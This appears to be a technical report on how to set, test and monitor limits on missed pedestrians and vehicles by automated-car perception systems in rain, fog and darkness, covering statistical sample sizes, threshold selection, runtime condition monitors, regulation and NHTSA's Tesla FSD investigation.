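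*Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that the distribution of driving risk should account for how vulnerable a road user is and whether they accepted the risk voluntarily. By this standard, pedestrians have a stronger claim to protection than an automated car's passengers, because they are more vulnerable and did not choose to be exposed to the risk, whereas the passengers chose to ride.

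### Thresholds for each kind of weather

One way to lower the miss rate in a bad condition is to lower the confidence threshold there. Taylor and colleagues measured how many false alarms this causes if the detector has to stay within their budget of 20% missed road users. For each condition they took n images and chose the highest threshold that satisfied

n/(n+1) × R + 1/(n+1) ≤ 0.20,

where R is the average share missed in those images. The term 1/(n+1) is a margin for small samples. With 100 images, R can be at most 19.2%. The expected share missed in new images is then at most 20%, provided that they come from the same kind of conditions.

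The table lists the miss rates given earlier alongside the false alarms per image, for DAWN's photographs of bad weather and for night images from BDD100K, a driving dataset.

| Test images | Images used to choose the threshold | Missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (DAWN) | All four kinds of bad weather | 25.1% | – |
| Each kind of bad weather (DAWN) | The same weather | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
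| Night (BDD100K) | Clear days | 28–36% | – |
| Night (BDD100K) | The same night condition | Within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

At 10 images a second, the system would raise between 430 and 1,170 false alarms a second at night. A tracker would discard many of them, but a car that braked for even a small fraction could hardly move. With this many false alarms, the system would still miss about one road user in five, which is far too many for a driverless car.

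A production system should do better, because this detector was trained on everyday photographs rather than driving images and had no radar or lidar. The counts also include distant vehicles that no car would need to brake for. The experiment shows that lowering the threshold cannot turn a poor night-time detector into a good one, but it does not show how many more false alarms a well-trained system would produce at a lower threshold.

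Taylor and colleagues then propose letting developers choose the price directly. Their setting λ is the number of false alarms a developer will accept to avoid one miss, and the total cost is

cost = λ × misses + false alarms.

The rule that minimizes the loss is to keep a box if the probability that it shows a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% when λ = 10. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought no advantage, as their loss was between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold.

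This result does not undermine limits for each condition, because it concerns a weighted total of misses and false alarms, in which a miss at midnight counts the same as one at noon. Suppose lowering the threshold finds one more person for every 3 extra false alarms by day, but only one for every 60 at night. A developer who accepts up to 10 extra false alarms to avoid one miss would lower the threshold by day and leave it alone at night. That keeps the weighted total down but leaves more people undetected in the dark. A limit on misses at night would force the developer to lower the threshold at night too or otherwise improve the system.

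This is early work, and parts of it are still only planned, including using λ to guarantee a limit on misses in each condition and testing smaller detectors. The rule's probabilities also need correcting in fog. In the DAWN fog images, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off showed real objects, so the rule rejected some boxes it should have kept.

### The price of a worst-case limit

The most immediate objection to strict limits in bad conditions is false braking, which is usually less dangerous than a miss. Oboril and colleagues calculate that on a motorway at 130 km/h, a one-second false alarm can cause a severe rear-end collision only if the next car is less than 20 metres behind. But drivers may switch off emergency braking if it often brakes without reason.

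Besides lowering the threshold, the developer can meet the limit by making the vehicle drive more slowly or fitting a better sensor. If neither is enough, the developer can exclude the condition from the operational design domain.

Barring automated cars from driving in a particular condition can increase total harm. Suppose that on wet nights human drivers hit five pedestrians per 100 million kilometres, an automated car would hit three, and the limit for automated cars is two. Keeping the automated car off the road leaves the driving to people, who hit two more pedestrians over the same distance. The limit for each condition should therefore take account of how well people drive in it.

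A fair comparison with human drivers needs detailed data. Koopman and Widen list light, road surface, road type, vehicle age and driver impairment among the factors that the human baseline has to include. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest.

Another difficulty is that developers can keep dividing conditions into narrower ones. This never lowers the worst-case figure, because the miss rate for a condition is an average of the rates for its parts. Wet nights might have a miss rate of 20%, but wet nights with heavy rain and no street lighting might have a rate of 40%. If developers eventually treated each pedestrian as a separate condition, an excellent detector would have the same worst-case miss rate as a poor one, 100%, even if it missed only one pedestrian.

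Merging conditions has the opposite effect. In the northern city in the earlier table, combining dry and wet nights would reduce the worst-case figure from 20% to 13.3% without any change to the car. A developer should therefore settle the list of conditions before testing. A separate condition makes sense when the miss rate changes substantially and the vehicle or its operator can tell that the condition applies, since otherwise nobody can act on the figure. Rain at night meets both requirements, unlike the exact position of a drop on the windscreen.

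Each split also leaves less data per condition. Oboril and colleagues advise against separating day from night when data are scarce, because a coarse but reliable model may be better than a detailed but unreliable one. That is sensible for estimating a total, but combining the data gives a more certain figure for day and night together, not for night alone. For a night-time limit, a cautious upper limit based on the few night-time data would be more useful.

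### Why total harm requires an average

The expected number of crashes is the sum of the risk in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs, so no worst-case figure can replace it. Oboril and colleagues calculate a fleet's failure rate this way. The table's last column is the share of driving time at each speed multiplied by the share of dangerous time on German motorways given earlier.

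| Speed | Share of driving time | Time in a dangerous situation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% | 7.2% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% | 11.3% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% | 1.4% |

If the miss rate is the same at every speed, as the paper assumes, 57% of the failures would happen between 100 and 130 km/h, where cars spend most of their time. The paper suggests instead that the slowest range contributes most to the failure rate, because dangerous situations are most frequent there. A developer who looked only at how frequent dangerous situations are in each range would work on the wrong range first.

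Applying several worst-case assumptions at once can also distort a total. To estimate how often a lidar detector would cause a severe crash, Oboril and colleagues assumed that every missed vehicle was stationary and that their own car was driving at the speed limit. The detector had 17 missed frames that mattered in 1.4 hours of recordings, which gave an estimate of one such crash every 0.4 hours. This is meant to be a lower limit on the time between crashes. They warn that such assumptions can give the worst situations too much weight. One remedy they suggest is to calculate stationary vehicles separately and multiply the result by the probability of approaching one.

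The average also matters for deciding whether automated vehicles should be on the road. A German ethics commission concluded in 2017 that licensing them is justifiable only if they can be expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen consider this condition necessary but not sufficient, because a fleet can reduce total harm while making the roads more dangerous for some people.

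### Single safety scores

Some researchers have tried to combine the quality of detection and the danger of a miss in one number. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest. The calculation works as follows:

1. Measure how many road users the system detects and tracks correctly, and how accurately it places them, with stricter requirements for those nearby.
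2. Predict which undetected road users could be involved in a collision, and estimate the impact speed.
3. Multiply each frame's result by a factor for the most serious of these possible collisions: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.
4. Reduce the score if the system takes too long to detect someone who is already dangerously close.

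In one example, the system detects five of nine road users, and the four it misses include a cyclist in danger of a fatal collision. Recall is 56%, but the safety score is 0. The safety score is therefore a worst-case figure within a single frame.

Averaging the score over a whole recording can again hide the worst case. A cyclist missed in 14 of 1,000 frames would lower the average by at most 1.4 percentage points, although 14 missed frames may be enough for a crash. The verbal ratings are also generous. On driving images from Karlsruhe, one detector found only 60% of the road users and scored 0.48, which is rated "good" on the scale, with a low probability of minor injuries.

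The score is better suited to comparing detectors. On the same images, a detector with an average precision of 0.64 got a slightly lower safety score (0.46) than one with an average precision of 0.51 (0.48), apparently because it missed more of the road users who mattered. Volk and colleagues ran these tests without rain or snow, although the score can account for the longer braking distance on a slippery road.

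The choice of score can affect how safe a system appears. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics* (2023) found no dominant consensus among measures of vehicle behaviour in motorway traffic and near-collisions. A developer who prefers a single score can still calculate it separately for each condition and report the lowest result. But a score of 0.48 is not a probability, so it can't be multiplied by exposure to estimate the number of crashes.

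### Crash rates of whole fleets

Crash rates from public roads avoid many of these problems because they measure actual harm. But the reports US companies must submit to the regulator NHTSA don't include mileage, and Scanlon and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

The same gap prevents a comparison between day and night. Suppose 30% of a fleet's crashes happen at night. If the fleet drives 15% of its miles at night, its crash rate per mile is 2.4 times as high at night as during the day. If it drives 45% of its miles at night, the same number of crashes gives a night rate about half the daytime rate.

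Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, recommend that companies publish their mileage and more detail about their crashes. As far as they know, only Waymo has done so, beginning in late 2024. Waymo groups the mileage by small areas of the map, which helps compare districts but does not provide a crash rate for wet nights. They mention weather as one way to divide future results.

An overall average can make a fleet look safe because of where and when it drives. In 2024, 39,345 people died on US roads over 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.2 per 100 million miles. This average includes snow, twilight, drunk drivers and old cars. An automated fleet that operates in fair weather on city streets could have a much lower rate without driving any better than a sober person in a modern car on the same streets.

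A software update can also end a good record, which *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives as a reason why a statistical improvement may not last. The paper urges companies to avoid "risk hot spots" as well as an increase in total harm. If a fleet seldom drove on wet nights, its average would be slow to reveal a new weakness in those conditions.

### Average and specific risk in aviation

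Aircraft engineers distinguish between the average risk per flight hour across a fleet and the specific risk on a particular flight, given the faults that aircraft already has. Certification rules for airliners limit the average risk of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour.

Suppose a backup valve has failed unnoticed on one flight in 100,000, and the main valve fails once in 10,000 flight hours. If losing both is catastrophic, the average risk is one in a billion per hour, which meets the limit. But on a flight where the backup has already failed, the risk is one in 10,000 per hour, 100,000 times the average.

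The European certification specification for large aeroplanes, CS-25, therefore adds a limit for catastrophes that require two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure has happened, the risk of the catastrophe must be no more than about one in 100,000 per flight hour. The valves in the example meet the average limit but not this one.

A wet night, like the hidden failure, raises the risk for everyone who encounters the vehicle at that time, but it is far more common and much easier to notice. A safety case for an automated vehicle could use the same pair of limits, a strict one for the average and a looser one for every condition. The system in the nurse's example would meet limits of one missed pedestrian in 5,000 encounters on average and one in 1,000 in any condition. If the share of encounters at night rose from 10% to 30%, the average would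 worsen to about one in 3,300 and break the first limit, even though the detector had not changed. A developer who adopted both limits would therefore have to keep measuring the share of the fleet's encounters that occur in each condition, as well as the detector's miss rates.

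## How much evidence one condition requires

A developer who sets a limit for every condition has to test the system in every condition, but most datasets contain few road users in the bad ones. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a camera detector on BDD100K images containing 24,650 labelled people. Only 375 appear in rain at night, and 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The detector missed 35% of people overall, 42% in rain at night and 77% in the fog. With only 22 people, the true miss rate in such fog could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 92%. Even that range assumes each person is an independent trial, which is doubtful because several may appear in the same image.

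### Trials without a miss

Showing that a miss rate is low takes far more trials. Suppose the limit is α and the system's true miss rate is exactly α. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a miss is (1 − α)ⁿ, and a worse system has an even smaller chance. To keep the probability of accepting a system that exceeds the limit at or below δ, the developer needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

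n ≥ ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α).

With an error probability δ of 5%, showing that the miss probability is below a limit α requires roughly 3 ÷ α trials without a miss. A limit of 1% requires 299 trials, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Reducing δ from 5% to 1% only raises the number for the 1% limit from 299 to 459.

ISO 21448 does not prescribe an error probability. According to Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard's example uses 67% confidence, or a 33% error probability. At that level, 111 trials would be enough for the 1% limit.

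These numbers are minimums, and a good system can easily fail the test. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a miss. If it misses one person, the developer can't just add more trials, because that would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The developer can choose a test that allows one miss, but only in advance, and it needs 473 trials. Betschinske and colleagues also examine sequential tests, which let the developer check the results as they arrive, but these usually need more data than the zero-failure test when the detector misses no one.

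When the miss rate is measured per encounter, each encounter in the condition counts as one trial, so driving on an empty wet road adds no trials. If 1% of encounters happen on wet nights, a developer who relies on ordinary driving needs about 30,000 encounters to collect 299 on wet nights.

### Counting frames or recordings

Counting each frame as a separate trial can overstate the evidence, because many frames may show the same pedestrian in the same coat and the same rain. Two 20-second recordings at 10 frames a second contain 400 frames, more than the 299 trials needed, but they may show only two pedestrians.

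For a series in which each value depends on the one before, *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives the approximate number of independent observations as

N × (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ),

where N is the number of frames and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring frames. If ρ is 0.9, 1,000 frames count as about 53 independent observations. If it is 0.99, they count as 5. The formula assumes that the correlation fades steadily with time, which is not true of dirt that stays on a lens for the whole drive.

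The safest approach is to count each recording as one trial, though recordings usually contain more information than that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which concerns tests of language models, explains that a group of results counts as a single observation only if the results are perfectly correlated. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) analysed 27,000 trials taken from 704 videos. Treating whole videos as the units made the confidence intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, the trials were equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones in the worst case, still many more than 704.

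Counting each recording as one trial can therefore be too strict, but a developer who wants to count more than one should first measure how correlated the trials within a recording are. Even separate recordings may not be independent if they come from the same drive.

### A threshold tested in another condition

Almost every result in Patel and Jung's October 2026 study depended on the choice between frames and recordings. They trained four lidar networks to detect cars on KITTI and four on nuScenes. Within each group, they merged boxes into one detection if at least three networks found the same car. They measured each detection's uncertainty in two ways, by how much the networks disagreed about the box and by how low their average confidence was. The system rejected any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

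The performance target was a limit on the share of accepted detections that were wrong, meaning boxes that did not match a labelled car. Patel and Jung calculated this share for each frame and averaged it over all frames. They selected thresholds with a method from *Learn then Test* (2021). They started with the strictest threshold, relaxed it step by step, and kept the last one for which a statistical test, at 5% error, still showed that the limit was met.

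They then applied the threshold unchanged to separate data from another condition and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The target was:

- applicable if the whole interval was within the limit;
- not applicable if the whole interval was above it;
- not determined if the interval extended to both sides.

A "not determined" result can hide a system that exceeds the limit, so Patel and Jung advise treating the condition as unverified.

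The target limits were 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, with limits of 5% and 10% added for exploration. Patel and Jung repeated each comparison with five random divisions of the same frames. When they counted each frame as a trial, 168 of the 240 comparisons gave a definite answer. The table shows the number of divisions, out of five, in which the target was not applicable, using whichever measure of uncertainty gave the worse result.

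| Threshold moved from → to | 1% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Near → far | 1 of 5 (KITTI) | At least 4 of 5 |
| Far → near | 3 of 5 (nuScenes) | None |
| Clear weather → rain | None | At least 4 of 5 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

No condition had the 2,995 frames needed to select a threshold for the 0.1% limit. Using a threshold in rain that had been selected in another condition therefore led to failures only at the looser, exploratory limits. In one case, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%.

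When Patel and Jung counted each recording as a trial, only 5 of the 240 comparisons gave a definite answer, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit. At the 1% target limit, selecting a threshold takes at least 299 recordings, and testing it takes another 368 because the test allows only a 2.5% error in each direction. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which only 24 show rain in daylight. A single test at 5% error that used all 24 and found no wrong detections could show only that the rate of wrong detections was below about 12%.

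The failures in rain therefore suggest a risk but do not establish it. The "rain" label also covers wet roads when no rain is falling, and the recordings labeled "rain" come from different places than the clear-weather ones.

The study measured wrong detections but not misses, so a system could meet the limits by rejecting nearly every detection. Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. On KITTI, the merged networks found 86% of the labelled cars before thresholding, so keeping 29% of those would leave only a quarter for the planner. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the planner, and suggest testing it in the same way. A safety case about missed pedestrians would depend mainly on this second target, which the study did not test.

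### Testing many conditions at once

The more conditions a developer tests, the more likely it is that a bad one passes by luck. If the true miss rate is right at the limit in all of k conditions, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ,

as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains for independent tests. With 20 conditions and a 5% error probability for each, it is 64%.

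This matters if the developer excludes the conditions that fail and allows driving in the rest, since some of the rest may have passed by luck. It also matters when the limits for all conditions are added together, as in the safety-case template by Salay and colleagues, because they all have to hold at the same time. It does not matter if the vehicle may drive only after passing all 20 tests, because a bad condition has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test.

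The usual correction is to divide the error probability by the number of conditions. For 20 conditions, each test then has an error probability of 0.25%, and a 1% limit requires 597 trials per condition instead of 299.

The number of conditions adds more trials than the correction does. Herd and colleagues point out that each added factor multiplies the number of conditions. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light, four types of road and three groups of road user make 180 conditions. With the correction, each condition would need 815 trials, for a total of 146,700.

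Repeated attempts cause the same problem. If a developer changes the software and retests it after each failure, five versions with miss rates right at the limit have a 23% chance of at least one pass.

### Recording more bad weather

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce road testing, using false emergency braking as their example. They concluded that every method had substantial shortcomings or missing steps and none could fully replace road tests.

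The most direct way to get more evidence about rain is to record more driving in it. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) gives the statistical basis for this by estimating separately how often obstacles occur and how often the system misses one. Showing directly that a car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres takes about 300,000 kilometres without a collision. Alternatively, the developer can show that obstacles occur less than once per 100 kilometres and that the system misses fewer than one in 1,000. If each part gets half of the 5% error probability, the second part takes at least 3,688 obstacles without a miss, which the test team can seek out.

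This approach assumes that the encounters test drivers seek out resemble those the vehicle will meet. If the drivers chase storms, their recordings will contain too many downpours. Importance sampling can correct the mix by weighting each encounter, but the weighted data provide less information. Suppose 240 of 300 recorded encounters are in downpours and 60 in drizzle, but four-fifths of those the vehicle will meet are in drizzle. After weighting, the 300 encounters provide only as much information as about 92 recorded in the correct proportions. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that used importance sampling to justify a shorter test distance. They say the method is difficult to apply because many factors describe a route and the frequency of each would have to be known.

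### Rain halls and simulation

A rain hall can produce a downpour on demand, but 299 runs past one dummy in one coat are not 299 independent trials of pedestrian detection. If the system can't detect pedestrians wearing one coat in 50, a test with a single coat will probably not reveal it. The test therefore needs many dummies, outfits and backgrounds. It also assumes that artificial rain causes the same misses as natural rain. This is doubtful, because measurements in such facilities have found uneven rainfall and small drops.

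Simulation can supply far more variety, and researchers can combine it with real tests without assuming that the simulator is accurate. *Sim2Val* (2025) compares real driving scenes with simulated copies of them and uses the relationship between the two to learn from additional simulated scenes. In one test at intersections, 138 real scenes combined with simulation gave an estimate as precise as one from 807 real scenes alone.

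The gain was so large because the simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995. With a correlation of 0.5, the 138 scenes would be worth only about 175 scenes under the standard formula. The test also measured the distance to the nearest vehicle, which a simulator can reproduce closely. To achieve a similar gain for misses, the perception system would have to miss the same pedestrians in simulation as in the real trials, and nobody can check this if the real trials contain no misses.

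*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) evaluates robot policies with a related method that also needs a small set of paired real and simulated trials to correct the simulator's bias. Even that small set may be hard to collect for a rare condition such as fog at dusk.

### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

If two sensors miss pedestrians independently, a developer can test each against a looser limit. Showing directly that both miss the same pedestrian in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. With independent misses, it is enough to show that each sensor misses fewer than one in 100, which takes 368 trials per sensor when the two tests split the 5% error probability. Gottschalk and colleagues derive this reduction in trials. If the misses have a correlation of 0.17, as in the earlier fog example, two sensors that each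 miss one pedestrian in 100 would both miss the same one about 18 times as often as the one-in-10,000 limit allows.

Developers can also pool similar conditions, assuming that the miss rate is about the same in each. In Herd and colleagues' data, combining rain at night with fog at dawn or dusk gives a miss rate of 44%, which is close to the rate for rain but far below the 77% in fog. Pooling is safer if the borrowed data come from a harder condition, such as using heavy rain data to test performance in light rain. But the developer has to show that the condition is harder. Yang and Bos, for example, found that lidar detectors missed fewer cars in heavier snow.

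Bayesian statistics is a more gradual way to borrow evidence. The developer states in advance which miss rates seem likely, perhaps from an earlier version of the system, and updates this "prior" with new data. When data are scarce, the prior can largely determine the result. In the test by Herd and colleagues, the system missed the only truck in fog at night, but their method gave an expected miss rate of 67% rather than 100%, because it started from an expected rate of 50%.

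Changing the prior can also shorten a test without adding evidence. For a 1% limit, switching from a flat prior to the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, reduces the requirement from about 300 trials without a miss to about 192. Betschinske and colleagues recommend a flat prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier results, and warn that even a small software change can make those results unrepresentative.

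Wrong weather labels can accidentally pool data from different conditions. Herd and colleagues moved some of their clear daytime results into the fog group to simulate such errors. They conclude that moderate mislabelling makes conditions look more alike but does not change which look worst. The effect on a small group can still be large. If 1% of the people seen on clear days, about 42, were labelled as being in fog at dawn or dusk, the apparent miss rate in that group would fall from 77% to 49%.

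## Recognising bad conditions while driving

In a test set, labelling fog as clear weather distorts a miss rate. A car that makes the same mistake on the road may keep driving in a condition that its developer excluded. Suppose 1% of encounters would happen in fog, the system misses 30% of road users there, and the car recognises the fog and stops driving 95% of the time. The fog it fails to recognise adds

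0.01 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.00015

to the miss rate per encounter, which is more than the entire limit of one in 10,000 in the stopped-car example. Excluding a condition from the operational design domain (ODD) therefore doesn't remove its term from the safety case. The developer still needs a measured figure for how reliably the car recognises it.

### Why a miss leaves no trace

A car usually has no record of a person it missed, because its planner receives the same list of detected objects as it would if the road were empty. The software therefore has to look for likely causes of a miss, such as fog or mud on a lens, or for side effects elsewhere in the data.

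When a detector misses a road user, it usually finds them a few seconds later, as the car gets closer. The tracker can therefore help reveal bad conditions by recording the distance at which each track began. If pedestrians usually first appear at 40 metres and the last five first appeared at about 15, the detection distance has probably shrunk. This check needs enough people on the road, and people who step out from behind vans can cause false alarms because they also first appear at close range. It also leaves out anyone the detector never finds.

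### Measuring the weather and checking the sensors

The rain sensor that controls automatic wipers shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle. Dry glass reflects nearly all of it to a receiver, but a drop on the outside lets some escape, and the loss indicates how much water is there. The sensor covers only a few square centimetres of glass and can't distinguish rain from a lorry's spray. The light sensor that switches on the headlamps responds to dusk and tunnels, but daytime fog can be bright enough that the headlamps stay off.

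A camera can estimate visibility by reversing Koschmieder's law. If it measures the difference in brightness between a lane marking and the road around it at two distances, d₁ and d₂, the fog's extinction coefficient is

σ = ln(difference at d₁ ÷ difference at d₂) ÷ (d₂ − d₁),

and the visibility is about 3 ÷ σ. Suppose the difference is 60 units at 20 metres and 33 units at 30 metres. Then σ is 0.06 per metre and the visibility is 50 metres. An error of 10% in the ratio would move the result to 43 or 60 metres, which is accurate enough to choose a lower speed. The method needs visible markings and even daylight. At night, the headlamps themselves light the nearer marking more strongly, so the software has to correct for that first.

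Other checks test whether a sensor is blocked. Mud on a camera produces a patch that stays the same while the rest of the image changes. A water drop is harder to detect because the image behind it still changes and loses only fine detail. Dirt on a lidar window causes very early echoes and weakens those from the road surface. Slush on a radar cover weakens the faint background echoes from the roadside. All of these checks can give false warnings in plain surroundings. For example, a grey sky barely changes from frame to frame, and an empty snowfield has little fine detail.

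### Disagreement, uncertainty and unfamiliar images

A second sensor can reveal some misses directly, because one sensor may report a road user where the other reports nothing. In the earlier example, two sensors each miss 1% of road users in clear air and 30% in fog, independently within each condition. They disagree about a road user in 2% of cases in clear air and in 42% of cases in fog:

2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.42.

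Suppose the software warns of bad conditions when its two sensors disagree about at least three of the last ten road users. It would give this warning for 86% of groups of ten in fog, but for only about one group in 1,200 in clear air. In fog, both sensors miss the same 9% of road users, so those misses produce no disagreement. An empty road has no road users to compare, so this method gives no warning before the first pedestrian appears.

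Developers can also run several networks on the same image. If only one of four networks reports a pedestrian, that is a reason for caution, even if the rule for combining their results discards that detection. A low confidence score is a similar warning, but a person has a score only if at least one network detected them. A general fall in the scores of other objects may indicate that conditions have deteriorated, but it can't show that the networks have missed a particular person.

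Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an image resembles the training data. In a common version, a network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the software measures how far this list is from those of the training images. It flags the image as unfamiliar if the distance exceeds a chosen limit. Examples of unfamiliar conditions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) include night driving with a network trained on daytime images, and rain or fog heavier than the developers anticipated.

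Unfamiliar inputs can also occur inside the operational design domain (ODD). A Chinese road sign is outside the ODD of a car built for Europe, but a rare European sign is inside it, and a network trained on only a few images of that sign may not have learned to recognise it. A monitor that compares the weather with a list of permitted conditions would not detect this problem.

How unfamiliar an image is does not always show how likely the detector is to miss something in it. If a developer adds thousands of foggy images to the training data, fog stops looking unfamiliar, even if the detector still misses most pedestrians at 40 metres. A worker in reflective strips on an otherwise ordinary street changes only a small part of the image, so a check on the whole image may not flag it as unfamiliar.

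### A fuzzy-rule monitor for missed detections

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the 2025 paper that reused the stopped-car example, tests a monitor that predicts misses from the conditions. The monitor uses rules of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect a miss" (or "expect no miss"). These rules are meant to be readable by engineers, unlike the internal computations of a neural network.

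The inputs are the weather, the type of scene, the time of day, and measurements of each image's brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. The learning algorithm sorts images with similar conditions into groups and keeps a typical example of each. A new image belongs to a group to the degree

μ = 1 ÷ (1 + D² ÷ σ²),

where D is the distance between its conditions and the typical example, and σ here is the spread of the group. At a distance of one spread the degree is 0.5, and at three it is 0.1. Each group has a rule, learned from whether the detector missed something in its images. "Fuzzy" refers to these partial degrees of membership.

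The team ran a standard camera detector, YOLOv5x6, on BDD100K images and trained the monitor on 6,127 of them. The algorithm found ten groups and linked two to misses. One was very dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights. The other was overcast city streets by day, which is harder to explain by light or weather. The team excluded both in its specification of the operational design domain (ODD). About 87% of the 2,626 images held back for testing fell within that ODD.

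The team then compared the monitor with three other classifiers and with random guessing. The table gives shares of all test images.

| Monitor | Miss, with warning | Miss, no warning | No miss, but a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 29.0% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 44.2% | 5.0% |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |

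The fuzzy monitor gave few false warnings, but only because it gave few warnings at all. It flagged about 4% of the images in which the detector had missed something. The detector had missed something in 55% of the flagged images, compared with 41% of all the monitor's test images, so the rules identify misses somewhat better than chance.

A second test counted only missed cars in the region directly ahead, where a miss could lead to a collision. The fuzzy monitor flagged none of these misses. The neural network flagged about 85% of them, but it also raised a warning in 77% of all images, so a car that acted on every warning would hardly be able to drive. These detection rates are based on only 10 to 15 dangerous misses, too few to rank the monitors.

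These results do not support the abstract's claim of a greater increase in safety than other monitors provide. The team attributes the small gain to having already excluded the bad conditions, but the detector still missed something in about two-fifths of the images. The first two columns of the table should add up to the same total for every monitor if all of them were tested on the same images, but the totals range from 40% to 48%.

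A further difficulty for use in a car is that the weather, scene and time of day came from the dataset's labels, and the team assumed that another component would detect when the car left its operational design domain (ODD). The experiment therefore tests whether known conditions predict misses, not whether a car can recognise those conditions. Readable rules may still help an engineer write an ODD, which was the other purpose of the work.

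### Slowing down, handing over, stopping or refusing to start

If 5% of driving takes place in fog, and a monitor recognises 95% of it but also warns during 5% of clear driving, half of its warnings will be false. A car that stopped at every warning would be of little use and might surprise the drivers behind it, so the response has to match the strength of the evidence.

Slowing down is the mildest response, and a car can adjust it continuously. In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the lidar in the earlier example detects a pedestrian at about 24 metres, and the formula that converts detection distance into speed gives 43 km/h on a wet road. That speed is practical in a town, but on a motorway the car may become a hazard if human drivers behind it are going much faster.

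Handing over to the driver takes time, and at 100 km/h a car covers 278 metres in ten seconds, more than five times the visibility in that fog. The driver may also see no better than the camera. A handover is therefore more useful before the car reaches the fog, and a car that hands over late should already be slowing down.

A driverless car has no driver to take over, so it has to reach a safe place and stop. If it stops in a live lane in fog, the next vehicle may hit it. Refusing to start avoids that problem, but only if the fog is already there when the trip begins.

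UN Regulation No. 157, which governs automated lane keeping, requires the system to adapt its speed to environmental conditions, including bad weather. The manufacturer must also have a strategy to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the detection range, for instance by blocking activation, returning control to the driver or slowing down. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop safely, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

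The regulation does not set a speed for each level of visibility. For systems limited to 60 km/h, the original maximum, it requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. With the wet-road deceleration and delay used earlier in this report, a car at that speed needs 43 metres to stop, so it would have to slow down after even a modest loss of range. A later amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, where the same loss matters much more. The UN's driverless rules of June 2026 rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, so a manufacturer will probably have to justify its own choice of speed for each level of visibility.

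Robotaxi operators can use forecasts, remote staff and readings from cars already on the road to respond to bad conditions across a whole fleet. In 2022, Waymo described using its cars' sensors to map fog in San Francisco. Permits can also set limits. When California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in 2022, it excluded heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet and snow. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service, and the companies still operating do not appear to publish the rainfall or visibility levels at which they suspend service. Without those thresholds, outsiders can't compare an operator's limits with a measured miss rate.

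### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", which is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. The US regulator NHTSA has been investigating whether the system works.

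On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the car, a 2021 Model Y, struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation software the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, based on this crash and three others. According to its opening summary, NHTSA wanted to assess how FSD detects and responds to reduced visibility, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed.

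NHTSA upgraded its investigation into Tesla FSD to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million, according to NHTSA's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The summary counts nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

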